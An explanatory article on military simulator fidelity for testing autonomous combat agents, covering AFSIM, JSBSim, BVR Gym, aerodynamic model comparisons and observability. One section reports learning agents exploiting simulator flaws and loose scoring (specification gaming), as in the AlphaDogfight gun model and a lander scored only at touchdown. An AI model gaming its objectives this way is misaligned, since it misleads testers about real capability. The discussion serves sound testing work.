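# High- and medium-fidelity military simulators for testing autonomous decision-making: what each can and cannot show

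## What a military simulator represents and what fidelity means

A military simulator is a computer program that computes how a combat situation changes in response to the participants' actions and what each participant can observe. Armed forces use simulators to train pilots, compare weapons and rehearse missions. They also use them to test software that makes decisions on its own, such as a program that flies a fighter and chooses when to turn, fire or withdraw. The software being tested is usually called the agent.

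*Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Frank Kendall, a former US Air Force secretary, regards simulations and exercises as key to operators' trust in collaborative combat aircraft, the uncrewed jets that are to fly alongside crewed fighters. But when an agent wins in a simulator, testers still have to determine what the win proves.

The agent that won the AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020, a contest run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, went on to beat an expert human pilot in simulated dogfights. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat* (Pierron and Lahire, 2026) describes the fights as one-on-one, within visual range, between F-16s armed only with cannons. Lockheed Martin's team, which came second, had trained its agent with full access to the state of the simulation, including facts about the opponent that a real aircraft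 would have to get from its sensors. The pilot's defeat is therefore evidence about close-range gunnery between matched aircraft, but it provides very little evidence about a missile fight at 80 kilometres with a jammed radar. To see why, a tester has to look at what the simulator contains.

### The parts of a simulator and one time step

Air combat simulators generally represent motion, sensors, weapons effects, communications and opponents, and they need a clock. According to *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026), the Brazilian Air Force's simulator, ASA, includes aircraft, radars, radar warning receivers, datalinks and missiles, and a behaviour tree (a branching set of rules) controls each aircraft.

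*BVR Gym* (Scukins, Klein and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source simulator for combat beyond visual range, where aircraft find each other by sensors rather than by sight. At each time step of its one-against-one scenario, the agent receives a list of numbers: its own speed, altitude and heading, the enemy's speed and altitude, the distance between the two and, if the enemy has fired, some figures about the launch point. The agent returns a desired heading, altitude and throttle setting. An autopilot turns these into rolls and changes of pitch, and a flight model computes the aircraft's new position and speed. The opponent, controlled by a behaviour tree that puts evading missiles ahead of attacking, also moves, as does any missile in the air. Over its flight, a missile accelerates, climbs into thinner air to extend its range, and then steers by proportional navigation, turning in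 proportion to how fast its line of sight to the target is rotating. The simulator checks for a hit, advances the clock and produces the next list of numbers.

Whoever builds the simulator decides how to represent each part. In BVR Gym, the agent receives the place an incoming missile came from but never the missile's position, because a radar would struggle to track so small an object at long range. Yet the agent always has the enemy aircraft's exact location, a simplification Scukins and colleagues chose in order to leave out radar limits and jamming. They took the missile's performance from public estimates because the real figures are secret. Builders often give communications even less attention, and many of the studies that Pierron and Lahire reviewed assume perfect or near-perfect links between teammates.

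Opponents are difficult to simulate for a different reason: no equation gives a pilot's next decision. *Autonomous Agent for Beyond Visual Range Air Combat* (2023) lists the pilot's complex behaviour in all phases of combat among the main challenges of simulations in which the computer controls every side.

Simulators also differ in how they advance time. Some move the clock in equal steps, while discrete-event simulations jump from one scheduled event to the next. *Unified Behavior Framework for Discrete Event Simulation Systems* (Kamrud, 2015) uses AFSIM, a US military framework, as a discrete-event simulation.

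### A formal description

A short notation makes it possible to say exactly how two simulators differ. Neary, Ellis and colleagues (2023), in *A Multifidelity Sim-to-Real Pipeline for Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, use a standard one, the partially observable Markov decision process, for an uncrewed ground vehicle called the Warthog. It has five elements:

- S, the set of possible states, where a state is a full description of the situation at one moment;
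- A, the set of actions open to the agent;
- P, the transition probabilities, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- Z, the set of possible observations;
- O, the observation probabilities, where O(s, z) is the probability that the agent receives observation z when the state is s.

A policy is a rule that maps what the agent has observed and done so far to its next action, or to a probability for each possible action. In practice, designers limit its input to a fixed number of recent observations.

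In a simulator, motion and weapons effects belong to P, and sensors belong to O. Datalinks mostly affect O because they change what an aircraft learns from its teammates. An opponent belongs to P because it is part of the agent's environment, so changing the opponent's tactics changes P even if the flight models stay the same. The clock also affects P because it sets how much can happen between decisions.

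Neary and colleagues describe the real Warthog, a simple simulator of it and a detailed simulator of it as three models with the same S, A and Z. These have to match, or the policy's inputs and outputs would no longer fit when it moved from one to another. Only P and O differ. In the simple simulator a physics engine moves the vehicle, speed commands take effect at once in the motor controllers, and the agent receives its exact position and speed. The detailed simulator also runs the whole control software of the real vehicle. There the agent receives estimates computed from noisy sensor readings, and messages between sensors, policy and motors arrive out of step. For the real vehicle, P and O are unknown. (Strictly speaking, a message still waiting for delivery is part of the state too, so the common S is itself a simplification.)

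Such a difference can change a test score. Suppose a missile fired from 40 kilometres always hits in one simulator but hits seven times in ten in another. The policy "fire at 40 kilometres, then turn for home" runs unchanged in both. It succeeds in every run of the first simulator and in about 70 per cent of runs in the second, though the agent, S, A and Z are the same.

A simulator is deterministic if, for every state and action, P assigns probability 1 to a single next state. It is stochastic if P spreads the probability over several next states, as with the missile that sometimes misses. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024) allows for both in its general definition.

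Observability depends on O. Under full observability, each observation is enough to identify the state. Under partial observability, it is not, because several states can produce the same observation or errors distort it. Observability is separate from chance, so a deterministic simulator can still hide the enemy.

Observability can vary within a single run of AFSIM's wargaming tool. *AFSIM* (West and Birkmire, 2019), an article in the journal of the US defence information centre CSIAC, explains that Red and Blue players see only what their own side's platforms have collected, while the referees see everything. The organisers can also degrade the flow of information between players on the same side.

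Official statements seem to conflict on how well simulators capture confusion in battle. The Air Force Research Laboratory's handout, *Advanced Framework for Simulation Integration & Modeling* (2022), lists "fog of war representation" among the framework's features. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Eliahu Niewood, who directs studies and analysis for the Department of the Air Force, said that the fog of war "is not something we really know how to incorporate". The two statements are probably about different things. The handout refers to tracking and combining sensor data, which belong to O. Niewood suggested building AI personas of commanders and operators as a remedy, so he seems to have had human judgement in mind. A simulator could have an excellent O and still not usefully represent how a tired commander reacts to it.

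### Fidelity, resolution and validity

Fidelity is how closely a simulator matches the real thing in a stated respect. In the notation above, it is how close P and O are to their real-world counterparts, and in which situations. People often confuse fidelity with two other properties.

Resolution is how finely a simulator divides up what it represents. A program that updates a missile's position a thousand times a second has fine resolution in time, but if its figure for drag is wrong, the path it computes will still be wrong. ACIMS, a modelling centre at Arizona State University, defines scope in the glossary on its *Education* pages as the portion of a system that a model covers, whatever the resolution. More of either takes more computing time, so a modeller with fixed resources has to trade scope against resolution, as ACIMS also notes.

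A model is valid if it is right for its purpose, so even a crude model can be valid. The ACIMS glossary describes the aim of simplification as making a model less complex while keeping it valid for a given set of conditions. In practice, according to STAT COE (2022), a US Department of Defense (DoD) centre for test methods, validation is usually a subjective process that ends in a yes or no, and a yes then holds for the model's entire lifetime without reassessment. The centre proposed a fidelity metric in response, but someone still has to choose which outputs to compare and under what conditions. The DoD has formal rules for validation, which matter most once a test programme has to defend its results.

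The Warthog experiments show how a simulator can be valid for one use and not for a closely related one. Neary and colleagues compared five runs of one route in their detailed simulator with four on the real vehicle and could hardly tell the paths apart. They then blocked that route with a barricade, so the agent had to go round the other side of a building. It succeeded in five consecutive simulated trials but failed on the real vehicle, because it could never turn to the heading that one stage of the route required. The researchers think the likely cause was error in the simulated dynamics when the vehicle turned on loose gravel. The detailed simulator had added realistic software and sensor noise to the simple one but used the same physics.

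It is therefore more useful to treat fidelity as a list of features than as one number. "High-fidelity" and "medium-fidelity" are relative labels with no common scale, and researchers use them for very different programs. All four simulators in the table below have been called "high-fidelity" somewhere in the literature. The entry for WUKONG, a closed-source air combat simulator, describes several studies that used it.

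| Simulator | Modelled in some detail | Simplified or left out |
|---|---|---|
| BVR Gym | F-16 flight, missile guidance | Radar limits and jamming; the agent has the enemy's exact location |
| WUKONG | Radar lock-on, missile guidance | Searching for the opponent, who is always visible |
| Detailed Warthog simulator | Control software, sensor noise, message timing | Wheel slip |
| AFSIM | Depends on the models the user installs | Depends on the models the user installs |

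An agent could do well in both WUKONG and BVR Gym, two "high-fidelity" simulators, without ever having to find an enemy aircraft. A test report is much harder to misread if it names the features the simulator models.

### Levels of model, and where AFSIM and JSBSim fall

Defence analysts also sort models by the size of the event they cover. West and Birkmire give the usual four levels:

| Level | Who or what interacts | Typical time span |
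|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Subsystems, such as a radio transmitter and a receiver | Seconds |
| Engagement | One against one | Minutes |
| Mission | Several against several | Hours |
| Campaign | Many against many | Days or longer |

These levels differ in scope, so a higher level is not a better or worse model of the same thing. Some effects appear only when the scope is wide enough. West and Birkmire give the example of fuel and munitions running down, which may be unnoticeable in a single engagement or mission but decisive in a campaign. Adding detail to the flight model would not reveal this effect.

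AFSIM (the Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration and Modeling) is mainly for simulation at the engagement and mission levels, though its developers have been extending it to small campaigns. Boeing built its predecessor between 2003 and 2013 to simulate air defence systems, then transferred it to the Air Force Research Laboratory. AFSIM is more a framework than a finished simulator. Users assemble platforms (aircraft, ships, tanks, satellites) from models for moving, sensing, processing information, communicating and using weapons, and they set the fidelity of each platform separately. An aircraft can be a point moving along a fixed line or a full model with six degrees of freedom, meaning it can move along and rotate about all three axes. Readers therefore learn very little from the statement that a system was tested in AFSIM unless they also know which models were used.

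AFSIM is still called "high-fidelity." *Lattice Annotated Temporal (LAT) Logic for Non-Markovian Reasoning* (2025) compares AFSIM's running time with that of an environment built on the video game StarCraft II. AFSIM was generally faster with five agents per team, but with twenty it fell behind as the number of actions per agent grew. The paper attributes this to AFSIM's high fidelity. That may be so, but running slowly does not show that a simulator is accurate.

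JSBSim represents much less. It is a flight dynamics model, which computes how an aircraft moves in response to its controls. To build BVR Gym on it, Scukins and colleagues had to add a missile model, an autopilot suited to long-range combat and a scripted opponent. On the four-level scale, JSBSim provides engineering-level detail about one aircraft, and BVR Gym is an engagement simulation built around it. The AlphaDogfight Trials also used JSBSim. Its realism requires more computing time. According to Pierron and Lahire, Lockheed Martin's team reported that processor speed limited its training, and the low-level manoeuvring policies took nearly a month to train on a machine with 64 processors.

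The two also differ in who can use them. Among the simulation systems in their survey, Gorton and colleagues knew of only one that was open source, JSBSim. DSIAC (2023), another US defence information centre, also describes AFSIM as "open-sourced", but only approved users get the source code, which is free, and US arms export rules restrict who can be approved. An outside researcher can therefore rerun a JSBSim experiment but may never get access to an AFSIM one.

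### Three jobs for a simulator

A simulator can serve as the world in which testers try out the agent, the place where the agent trains, or the internal model it uses to plan. AFSIM has served as a test world for air vehicle autonomy at DARPA, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and elsewhere. A test world should be close to reality in the features that the test is about, while a training simulator has to be fast because an agent may need millions of steps to learn. Neary and colleagues trained in their simple simulator because control software like the Warthog's typically cannot run faster than real time.

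Using one simulator for both training and testing is convenient but risky. The agent may have learned to exploit that simulator's errors, and rerunning the test there will only reproduce its success. One safeguard is to train and test in different simulators. *Learning Environment for the Air Domain (LEAD)* (Strand, Gorton and colleagues, 2023) describes a system from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment that can connect to other simulation software through standard protocols, so an agent can learn in one simulator and act in another of different fidelity.

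Designers simplify an internal model because it has to be faster still: a planning agent uses it to compare plans during the fight. The Tactical Battle Manager, an air combat agent, tries out each candidate plan in a lightweight version of AFSIM but is tested in the full version, so a plan that wins in the lightweight version can still lose in the test.

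## Deciding how much physical detail a test needs

People who need a model tend to ask for the most detailed one available. Persing, Bellish and colleagues report in *An Investigation of the Impact of Aerodynamic Model Fidelity on Close-In Combat* (2005) that clients of the US National Air and Space Intelligence Center (NASIC) often requested a flight model with six degrees of freedom for work that did not seem to need one. A simple model costs little more than an analyst's pay, but one based on small-scale wind tunnel tests and valid in ordinary flight costs about $400,000, and one that stays valid after the wing has stalled costs millions.

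A tester can avoid much of this expense by working backwards from the result:

1. Write down the claim that the test should support, including the kind of fight, the weapons and the measure of success.
2. List the physical effects that could reverse the claim.
3. Vary each effect over its plausible range and run the test again.
4. Pay for more detail only where the answer changes.

Suppose a tester wants to show that agent A wins more long-range missile fights than agent B, but knows the aircraft's thrust only to within 10 per cent. If A still wins more with thrust 10 per cent higher and 10 per cent lower, a better engine model will not change the conclusion. If B overtakes A when thrust drops by 5 per cent, the tester has to find out what the thrust really is.

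The third step is a sensitivity test. Vilenius and Hoffren (1998), in *Sensitivity of air combat maneuvers to aircraft-modeling uncertainties*, ran one for close combat, varying six parameters of a fighter model over nine typical manoeuvres. Weight mattered most. Maximum lift, thrust and drag were also important, while roll performance was secondary. Because the manoeuvres were predetermined, the test could not show what a pilot or an agent would do differently in the altered aircraft.

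Varying one factor at a time can also miss effects that depend on each other. A longer-ranged missile may help little until the aircraft carrying it is stealthy enough to get within range unseen. Liu, Zhang and Li used a factorial design in *Simulation and Effectiveness Analysis on One versus One Beyond Visual Range*, setting each factor at a high and a low value and testing every combination. Their three factors (stealth, missile range and altitude) need 2³ = 8 combinations, but ten factors would need 1,024, so it makes sense to shorten the list with one-at-a-time tests first.

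Researchers can also add physical detail after the basic design works. Greco (2026) prototyped dogfighting agents in toy models and then moved the same set-up to JSBSim.

### One fighter, three models

Persing's team, from NASIC and NASA's Langley Research Center, studied the airframe's aerodynamics, one item on such a list, in depth. They modelled the same fighter three times, at very different costs. In the table, angle of attack is the angle at which oncoming air meets the wing, and sideslip is the angle at which it arrives from the side.

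| Model | Basis | Range of wind tunnel data | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEM3 (high fidelity) | Large wind tunnel model, tested both fixed and moving | Angle of attack from −180° to 180°, sideslip from −90° to 90° | About $1.7 million |
| SCaRE (medium) | Small epoxy model, tested only in fixed positions | Angle of attack from −10° to about 35°, sideslip of −5°, 0° and 5° | About $400,000 |
| Hercules (low) | Point mass with estimated lift and drag | None | About a quarter of a person-year |

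Hercules explicitly models no aerodynamics beyond lift and drag. The team chose simple formulas for how quickly the aircraft responds to the stick, so that it would handle well everywhere.

For a fair comparison, everything except the aerodynamics had to be the same. All three versions used one engine model, and the team corrected the drag of GEM3 and SCaRE so that it matched that of Hercules at any given lift. This equalised their specific excess power, the rate at which an aircraft can gain energy for its weight:

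P = V(T − D)/W

Here V is speed, T thrust, D drag and W weight. The team then checked in the simulator that the three versions accelerated and held turns alike. All three also had the same radar, gun, missiles and displays. The team deliberately left one difference, the maximum lift at high angles of attack. This lift depends on whether the aircraft can balance itself at such an angle, which is part of the aerodynamics under study.

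The fights took place in a Langley simulator with two cockpits, each inside a sphere 40 feet across that displayed the opponent. They began at 15,000 feet from one of two positions. In the first, the aircraft approached head-on from about a mile apart, slightly above the speed at which they turned best. The pilots could not manoeuvre until they had passed each other, which led to a traditional turning fight. In the second, the aircraft started slowly and side by side, which forced the pilots into a "scissors", where each weaves to try to end up behind the other.

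There were also two sets of weapons, each with a gun. The tail-aspect missile worked only from within 45 degrees of the target's tail. The all-aspect missile could hit from any direction, and its seeker could turn up to 90 degrees off the nose, following a sight on the pilot's helmet.

Three pilots with Air Force or Navy backgrounds flew all the combinations without knowing which model they or their opponent had. They repeated each pairing at least five times, and over three days the team recorded 424 engagements of up to two minutes each.

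### Where the cheap model was good enough

In the turning fight with tail-aspect missiles, the kill counts gave no consistent ranking of the models. SCaRE beat GEM3 by about two to one, GEM3 did slightly better than Hercules, and Hercules did slightly better than SCaRE. Luck could account for much of this. The pilots scored 78 kills in these fights, or about 26 for each pair of models if the kills were evenly spread. With 26 kills, a two-to-one result is about 17 to 9, and two identical aircraft would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in six. Pilot skill also mattered. In the turning fights with all-aspect missiles, one pilot beat another by 28 kills to 6.

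The pilots had also found a tactic the team did not intend, firing their guns head-on as the aircraft passed each other in what was supposed to be a missile fight. When the researchers counted only kills by all-aspect missile, the three models were roughly equal.

The flight recordings were more informative. With the older weapons, GEM3 spent clearly more time in the 45-degree cone behind its opponent's tail than either of the others did. With all-aspect missiles, it tended to reach a firing position before SCaRE, but its lead was typically only about 2 degrees. If both pilots had continued attacking, most of these fights would have ended with both aircraft destroyed. A study that counts first shots might therefore need the $1.7 million model even if a study that counts kills in the same fights does not. This is why the claim in step 1 has to include the measure of success.

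The point-mass model did well here because the fight depended mostly on energy, which the team had matched, and on a missile that did much of the turning. Thrust, drag and weight were also among the quantities that mattered most in Vilenius and Hoffren's work. The result therefore supports using a simple model with accurate performance figures, but we can infer little from it about a model whose drag is a guess. The model also has to represent the right kind of aircraft. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) warns that conclusions about fighters drawn from small-drone simulators would probably be invalid, because the aircraft differ so much in speed and manoeuvrability.

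### Where it failed

In the scissors, Hercules, the model that needs the least computation, won easily. With all-aspect missiles, it got the first shot about four times as often as GEM3 and nine times as often as SCaRE. Its average angular advantage was 58 degrees over GEM3 and 81 degrees over SCaRE. Small differences in handling had time to add up because the pilots manoeuvred for about 40 seconds before either had a valid shot, compared with less than 10 seconds in most turning fights.

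They also spent much of that time at high angles of attack, where air no longer flows smoothly over the wing and modellers need experimental data to capture the changes in lift and stability. Only GEM3 had a full set of this data. Hercules followed a preset curve for maximum lift without computing whether the aircraft could balance at that angle. This gave it more lift than the other two, so it could fly more slowly and get behind them.

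Hercules's nose was also unrealistically steady. All the pilots remarked on how well it could track a target, whatever the manoeuvre. That steadiness would distort any test that depends on aiming a gun.

Persing and colleagues conclude that slow fights at high angles of attack and precise tracking, as in gunnery, need a high-fidelity model. They consider a point-mass model adequate for combat beyond visual range with little close fighting, and also where aircraft carry all-aspect missiles with helmet sights. That last exemption is too broad, because it fits their turning fights but not the scissors fights, which produced the four-to-one and nine-to-one results with those same missiles.

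### Combat beyond visual range

A simple airframe model is easier to justify at long range. Persing and colleagues summarise a study of combat beyond visual range that NASIC and the Air Force Research Laboratory published in 2003. It compared a full aerodynamic model, a simplified model that reproduced only the aircraft's characteristic responses, and a version of the simplified model without yaw, the turning of the nose from side to side. The choice of model had no discernible effect on the ratio of kills to losses, the shooter's energy at missile launch or the results of the shots.

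The researchers had not expected the simulator's visual system to have an effect, but it did. For an agent, the equivalent of the visual system is the information it receives, which is a separate choice from the airframe.

The airframe result is plausible because pilots at long range usually avoid violent manoeuvres to save energy. Scukins and colleagues give this as their reason for letting the agent in BVR Gym command only heading, altitude and throttle. But the 2003 study compared versions of an airframe in fights between human pilots. It did not vary the missile's drag or motor, which most testers would rank among the most important physical details in a missile fight.

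### More detail, more ways to be wrong

SCaRE cost far more than Hercules and handled more like a real aircraft, but after long, aggressive manoeuvring it sometimes fell into a spin from which no pilot could recover, a fault Hercules did not have. The researchers did not believe the real aircraft would do this and blamed the limited aerodynamic data. They advise discarding any run in which the spin occurs, and warn that a medium-fidelity model can appear to perform better than the cheap one when it is no better, or even worse.

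SCaRE used roughly the same equations as GEM3, but its measurements covered only three sideslip angles and angles of attack up to about 35 degrees. The team had to estimate how the aircraft behaved while rotating. SCaRE's control system coordinated rolls better than any real control system could, because its designers had perfect knowledge of the simulated aerodynamics.

Discarding runs that end in a spin is reasonable when the fault is obvious, but it can bias the result. Suppose an aggressive agent spins in 20 of 100 runs, while a cautious one never does. If those 20 runs are discarded, the aggressive agent is scored only on fights in which its tactics stayed within the model's limits. It is safer to report the number of discarded runs for each agent and to repeat those starting positions in a better model.

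The study compared the models only with one another, so it does not show how accurately GEM3 represents the real aircraft. Even GEM3 relied on estimates for the effects of high speed. Persing and colleagues expect the scissors results to vary with the aircraft and with how well each model represents its behaviour at high angles of attack.

### Why an agent is a harder test of the model than a pilot

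Three pilots who flew for three days without being told which version of the model they were flying had little time to learn each version's faults, although they soon noticed that some performed better than others. A learning agent practises for far longer, and its training reinforces whatever scores well. *Quad2Plane* (2022), a paper on training small aircraft, describes policies that learn to exploit simulator features that do not exist in the real world.

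*Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls the resulting overestimate simulation optimization bias. Let J(θ, ξ) be the expected score of policy θ when the physical parameters are ξ, and let Ĵₙ(θ) be an estimate of its average score from n simulators with randomly varied parameters. Training selects the policy with the highest estimate, and the bias is

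E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max E[J(θ, ξ)] ≥ 0,

where both maxima are over policies. The bias cannot be negative because the average of a maximum is at least as large as the maximum of the averages.

The more widely an agent searches, the more it gains from the simulator's errors. Suppose two manoeuvres each work half the time in reality, and errors in the simulator make each look 10 percentage points better or worse, independently and with equal probability. On average the simulator is right about both, but the agent picks whichever looks better. There is a 75 per cent chance that at least one appears to work 60 per cent of the time, so the average score of the agent's choice is 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 55 per cent. With ten such manoeuvres to choose from, the average score is almost 60 per cent, although the real success rate is still 50. A pilot who relies on a few trained manoeuvres gains less from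 the simulator's errors.

Some of the documented cases are plain software faults. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) recounts how in 1997 a researcher named Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to design brakes for aircraft landing on a carrier. The algorithm almost immediately produced apparently near-perfect designs, even for heavy bombers, because it had found forces so large that they overflowed the simulator's calculation. In the video game NERO, evolved robot fighters learned a wiggle that let them walk up vertical walls. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour from across machine learning, including several kinds of loophole, and concludes that such behaviour is commonplace in modern AI.

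The AlphaDogfight Trials are a less clear-cut case, because the physics worked as intended. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes the gun as a cone 2 degrees wide that extended from 500 to 3,000 feet in front of the aircraft. An opponent inside the cone lost health, and did so faster at closer range. The agents did not have to account for bullet travel time, and they received the opponent's position without sensor noise.

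These rules favour an agent that can point its nose very precisely, and the agents learned to attack head-on. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) reports that the winning agent beat the human pilot 5–0, mostly with quick kills as the aircraft met. The pilot used tactics like those for a real F-16. He survived the early passes only in the last fight, by manoeuvring sharply out of the plane of the fight, but he still lost.

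DeepMind (2020) uses the term specification gaming for behaviour that literally satisfies an objective without achieving what its designer intended. The head-on attacks do not quite fit this definition, because the aim was to win simulated dogfights and the agents won them. But a tester who wanted to claim that the agent would win with a real gun would have to put the gun model first on the list in step 2. Neither published account describes a rerun with a more realistic gun, so it is unknown how much of the 5–0 result was due to flying skill.

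Pope and colleagues found that the same network produced slightly different outputs on different graphics processors. The differences were only about one millionth, but with the agent making 50 decisions a second, they sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team therefore limited the agent's inputs to six decimal places and its actions to two.

Leaving a part out of a simulation can also make the aircraft too capable. The F-16 is unstable without its flight control system, and Search describes the pilot's stick movements as requests to that system. In *Learning-Based Multi-Stage Strategy for a Fixed-Wing Aircraft to Evade a Missile* (2025), the agent moved the control surfaces of a simulated F-16 directly, so that no flight control system would limit its manoeuvres. An evasion learned this way may include movements that the real aircraft's system would prevent.

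An agent may also give up safety margins if the simulator does not penalize it for doing so. *Praxist* (2026) describes an AI system that tuned a landing controller in a simple simulator and raised its success rate from 4 to 100 per cent. The simulator supplied the exact state and left out disturbances of a real descent. The paper warns that a controller tuned there may keep too little control in reserve to handle them. It also notes that scoring stopped when the first leg touched the ground, so a lander that then bounced or tipped over could still count as a success.

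### Adapting the procedure

The list in step 2 has to cover what the agent might do as well as what pilots normally do. Aerospace America reports that during real flights in a project called Have Remy, to turn left, an agent banked right and pushed the nose away, leaving the crew floating in their seats. Few pilots would turn that way, so a tester who built the list from pilots' habits might never check how the model behaves at negative angles of attack. SCaRE had measurements only down to −10 degrees.

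Step 3 should include two kinds of run. In one, the tester changes the physics and keeps the trained policy fixed, which shows how well that policy performs when the physics is wrong. In the other, the agent trains again under the changed physics, which shows whether it finds a new tactic that depends on the change. The second kind takes much more computing, so testers may have to limit it to the effects that look easiest to exploit.

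Modelling errors do not always make an agent perform worse. *Reinforcement Meta-Learning for Interception of Maneuvering Exoatmospheric Targets with Parasitic Attitude Loop* (2020) tested how such errors affected a learned interceptor designed to adapt during flight. A crude model of sloshing fuel made it slightly less accurate. The researchers also varied the interceptor's mass distribution, and they suspected that some versions were easier to control and that the policy took advantage of this. Testers should therefore be as suspicious of an unexplained improvement as of a failure.

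The agent's behaviour can also suggest that a simulator needs more physical detail. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a policy that swung the rudder rapidly from side to side in simulation, making the aircraft's nose swing too. Before trusting such a policy, a tester should check that the simulated rudder cannot move faster than a real one.

Testers can also easily record how much of each fight the agent spends outside the range of the model's measurements. Persing and colleagues made a similar tally of angles of attack, which helped them explain the scissors results. If an agent tested in SCaRE wins mostly at angles of attack above 35 degrees, its wins depend on extrapolated aerodynamics, and better data for those angles is worth paying for.

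## Deciding what the agent can see and what is left to chance

After choosing a flight model, a tester still has to decide how much of the true situation the agent observes and how much of the outcome depends on chance. The amount of physical detail in the flight model determines neither. Pierron and Lahire list several studies that used the same flight model, JSBSim, with very different sensors. Lockheed Martin's AlphaDogfight agent received the opponent's exact position and speed. Bae's group gave its agent a forward-facing radar whose errors grew with distance. Kong's group limited radar to a cone reaching 20 nautical miles and let teammates communicate only within 6,000 feet. B-ACE, an open-source simulator for long-range combat, has much simpler flight physics than JSBSim, yet its agents see enemy aircraft only inside the radar's cone.

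The two settings can also be changed independently, except for sensor noise, which belongs to both because it is random and obscures the true state. A test report should therefore list sensor noise separately.

### Switching off hidden information

If the agent receives the complete state, the tester can see how well it decides when it knows everything. A loss cannot then be due to missing information, so failures are easier to trace. Agents also learn faster this way, according to Pierron and Lahire.

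If the agent is given full information, the test no longer measures anything it does to find things out, such as searching, choosing when to switch on its radar or remembering an aircraft that has dropped off the screen. Gorton and colleagues report that Bae's group improved its agent substantially by adding a memory layer to the network, especially where the agent could see less. A tester who tried that agent only with full information might conclude that the memory helped very little.

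### Switching off chance

Without chance, the same agent in the same starting position always produces the same fight. One run gives the result, and if the tester changes one line of the agent's code and the result changes, the code is responsible. With chance, the tester needs many more runs. (Even a deterministic simulator repeats a fight exactly only if the agent's outputs repeat too. The tiny rounding differences that Pope and colleagues found between graphics processors were enough to prevent this.)

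Removing chance from a simulator hides the benefit of firing a second missile in case the first misses. Suppose a missile hits 70 per cent of the time. One policy fires a single missile and turns for home, while another fires two. If the builder makes every missile hit, the second policy only wastes a missile. If missiles can miss, and the misses are independent, the second policy destroys the target in 1 − 0.3² = 91 per cent of runs, compared with 70 per cent for the first.

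How the builder removes chance also matters. The builder can make every missile hit, or can keep the random draws but fix the seed, the number that starts the random number generator, so that the same missiles miss in every run. An agent that trains or plans on one seed may then learn which missiles will miss. *Lookahead-Bounded Q-Learning* (2020) explains that the best score achievable by knowing the outcomes in advance is an upper bound on what an ordinary policy can achieve, but that the bound can be quite loose. For example, an agent that knows how a coin will land is always right, while an ordinary agent can expect to be right half the time.

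Opponents can be predictable as well. Gorton and colleagues cite a survey in which 25 pilots considered deterministic opponents essential for basic training, but wanted challenging ones only for more advanced work. Testers have another reason to vary the opponent, because an agent can memorise how to beat a fixed routine.

### A convoy and a scout

In an invented example, a convoy has to take route A or route B. A patrol is on route A with probability 0.7 and otherwise on route B. The convoy scores 100 if it avoids the patrol and 0 if it does not.

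Two planners are given these odds. The direct planner takes whichever route is best according to the information it has. The scouting planner always sends a scout first, which lowers its score by 10 points, and the scout's report is right 90 per cent of the time.

If the simulator hides the patrol, the direct planner takes route B, succeeds 70 per cent of the time and scores 70. The scouting planner follows the scout's report and scores 90 − 10 = 80. It should follow the report even when the scout places the patrol on route B, the less likely route, because that report is usually right. The scout places the patrol there in 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34 per cent of runs, and is correct in 0.27/0.34, or about 79 per cent, of those.

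If the simulator instead gives both planners the patrol's location, the direct planner always succeeds and scores 100. The scouting planner also always succeeds, but it scores 90 because it loses 10 points for using a scout it did not need. The two simulators therefore rank the planners in opposite order.

Removing chance can reverse the ranking too. Suppose the builder puts the patrol on route A in every run and makes the scout always right, but still hides the patrol from the planners. The direct planner, which uses the original odds, takes route B and scores 100, while the scouting planner scores 90.

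| Simulator | Direct planner | Scouting planner |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol hidden, chance on | 70 | 80 |
| Patrol revealed, chance on | 100 | 90 |
| Patrol hidden, always on route A | 100 | 90 |
| Patrol revealed, always on route A | 100 | 90 |

If the builder had instead fixed the patrol on route B and kept it hidden, the direct planner would have scored 0. The score in a deterministic test like this depends mostly on which case the builder happened to choose.

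A scout who is right 90 per cent of the time is worth up to 20 points when the patrol is hidden and chance is turned on. If the simulator reveals the patrol, any points spent on the scout are wasted, so a tester can't learn what reconnaissance is worth from that simulator, however many times it runs.

### Full information as an upper bound

The score of 100 is still useful. For a single agent, the best achievable average score with full information is an upper bound on the best achievable score without it. The reason is that an agent with full information could always ignore the extra facts and act as if it did not have them. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) proves the bound for sequences of decisions. For one decision it comes down to

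max over a of Σ b(s) Q(s, a) ≤ Σ b(s) [max over a of Q(s, a)],

where the sums run over the states s, b(s) is the probability of state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected score of action a in that state. On the left, the agent has to choose one action for all the states it considers possible. On the right, it chooses the best action for each. For a convoy without a scout, the left side is the larger of 30 (route A) and 70 (route B), and the right side is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 100 = 100. The scouting planner's 80 falls in between.

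The bound is most useful for showing what better information cannot achieve. If mines on both routes meant that even a fully informed convoy could get through only 60 per cent of the time, no scout could raise the figure above 60. Testers can conclude much less from a high score with full information, as the gap between 100 and 80 shows. They also seldom know the best achievable score, because they know only what their own agent scored, and a better agent might score more.

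Assuming full information is riskier inside a planning agent's internal model. A common shortcut is to plan as if the true state will become visible after the next action. *Value-Function Approximations* notes that some planners built this way never choose actions that gather information, although others do. Suppose such a planner controls the convoy and can also wait for an hour without penalty. It values route B at 70, the scout at 90 and waiting at 100, because its model assumes the patrol's location will be visible after the wait. So it waits, and if the location is still unknown an hour later, it repeats the calculation and waits again.

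### When the bound does not hold

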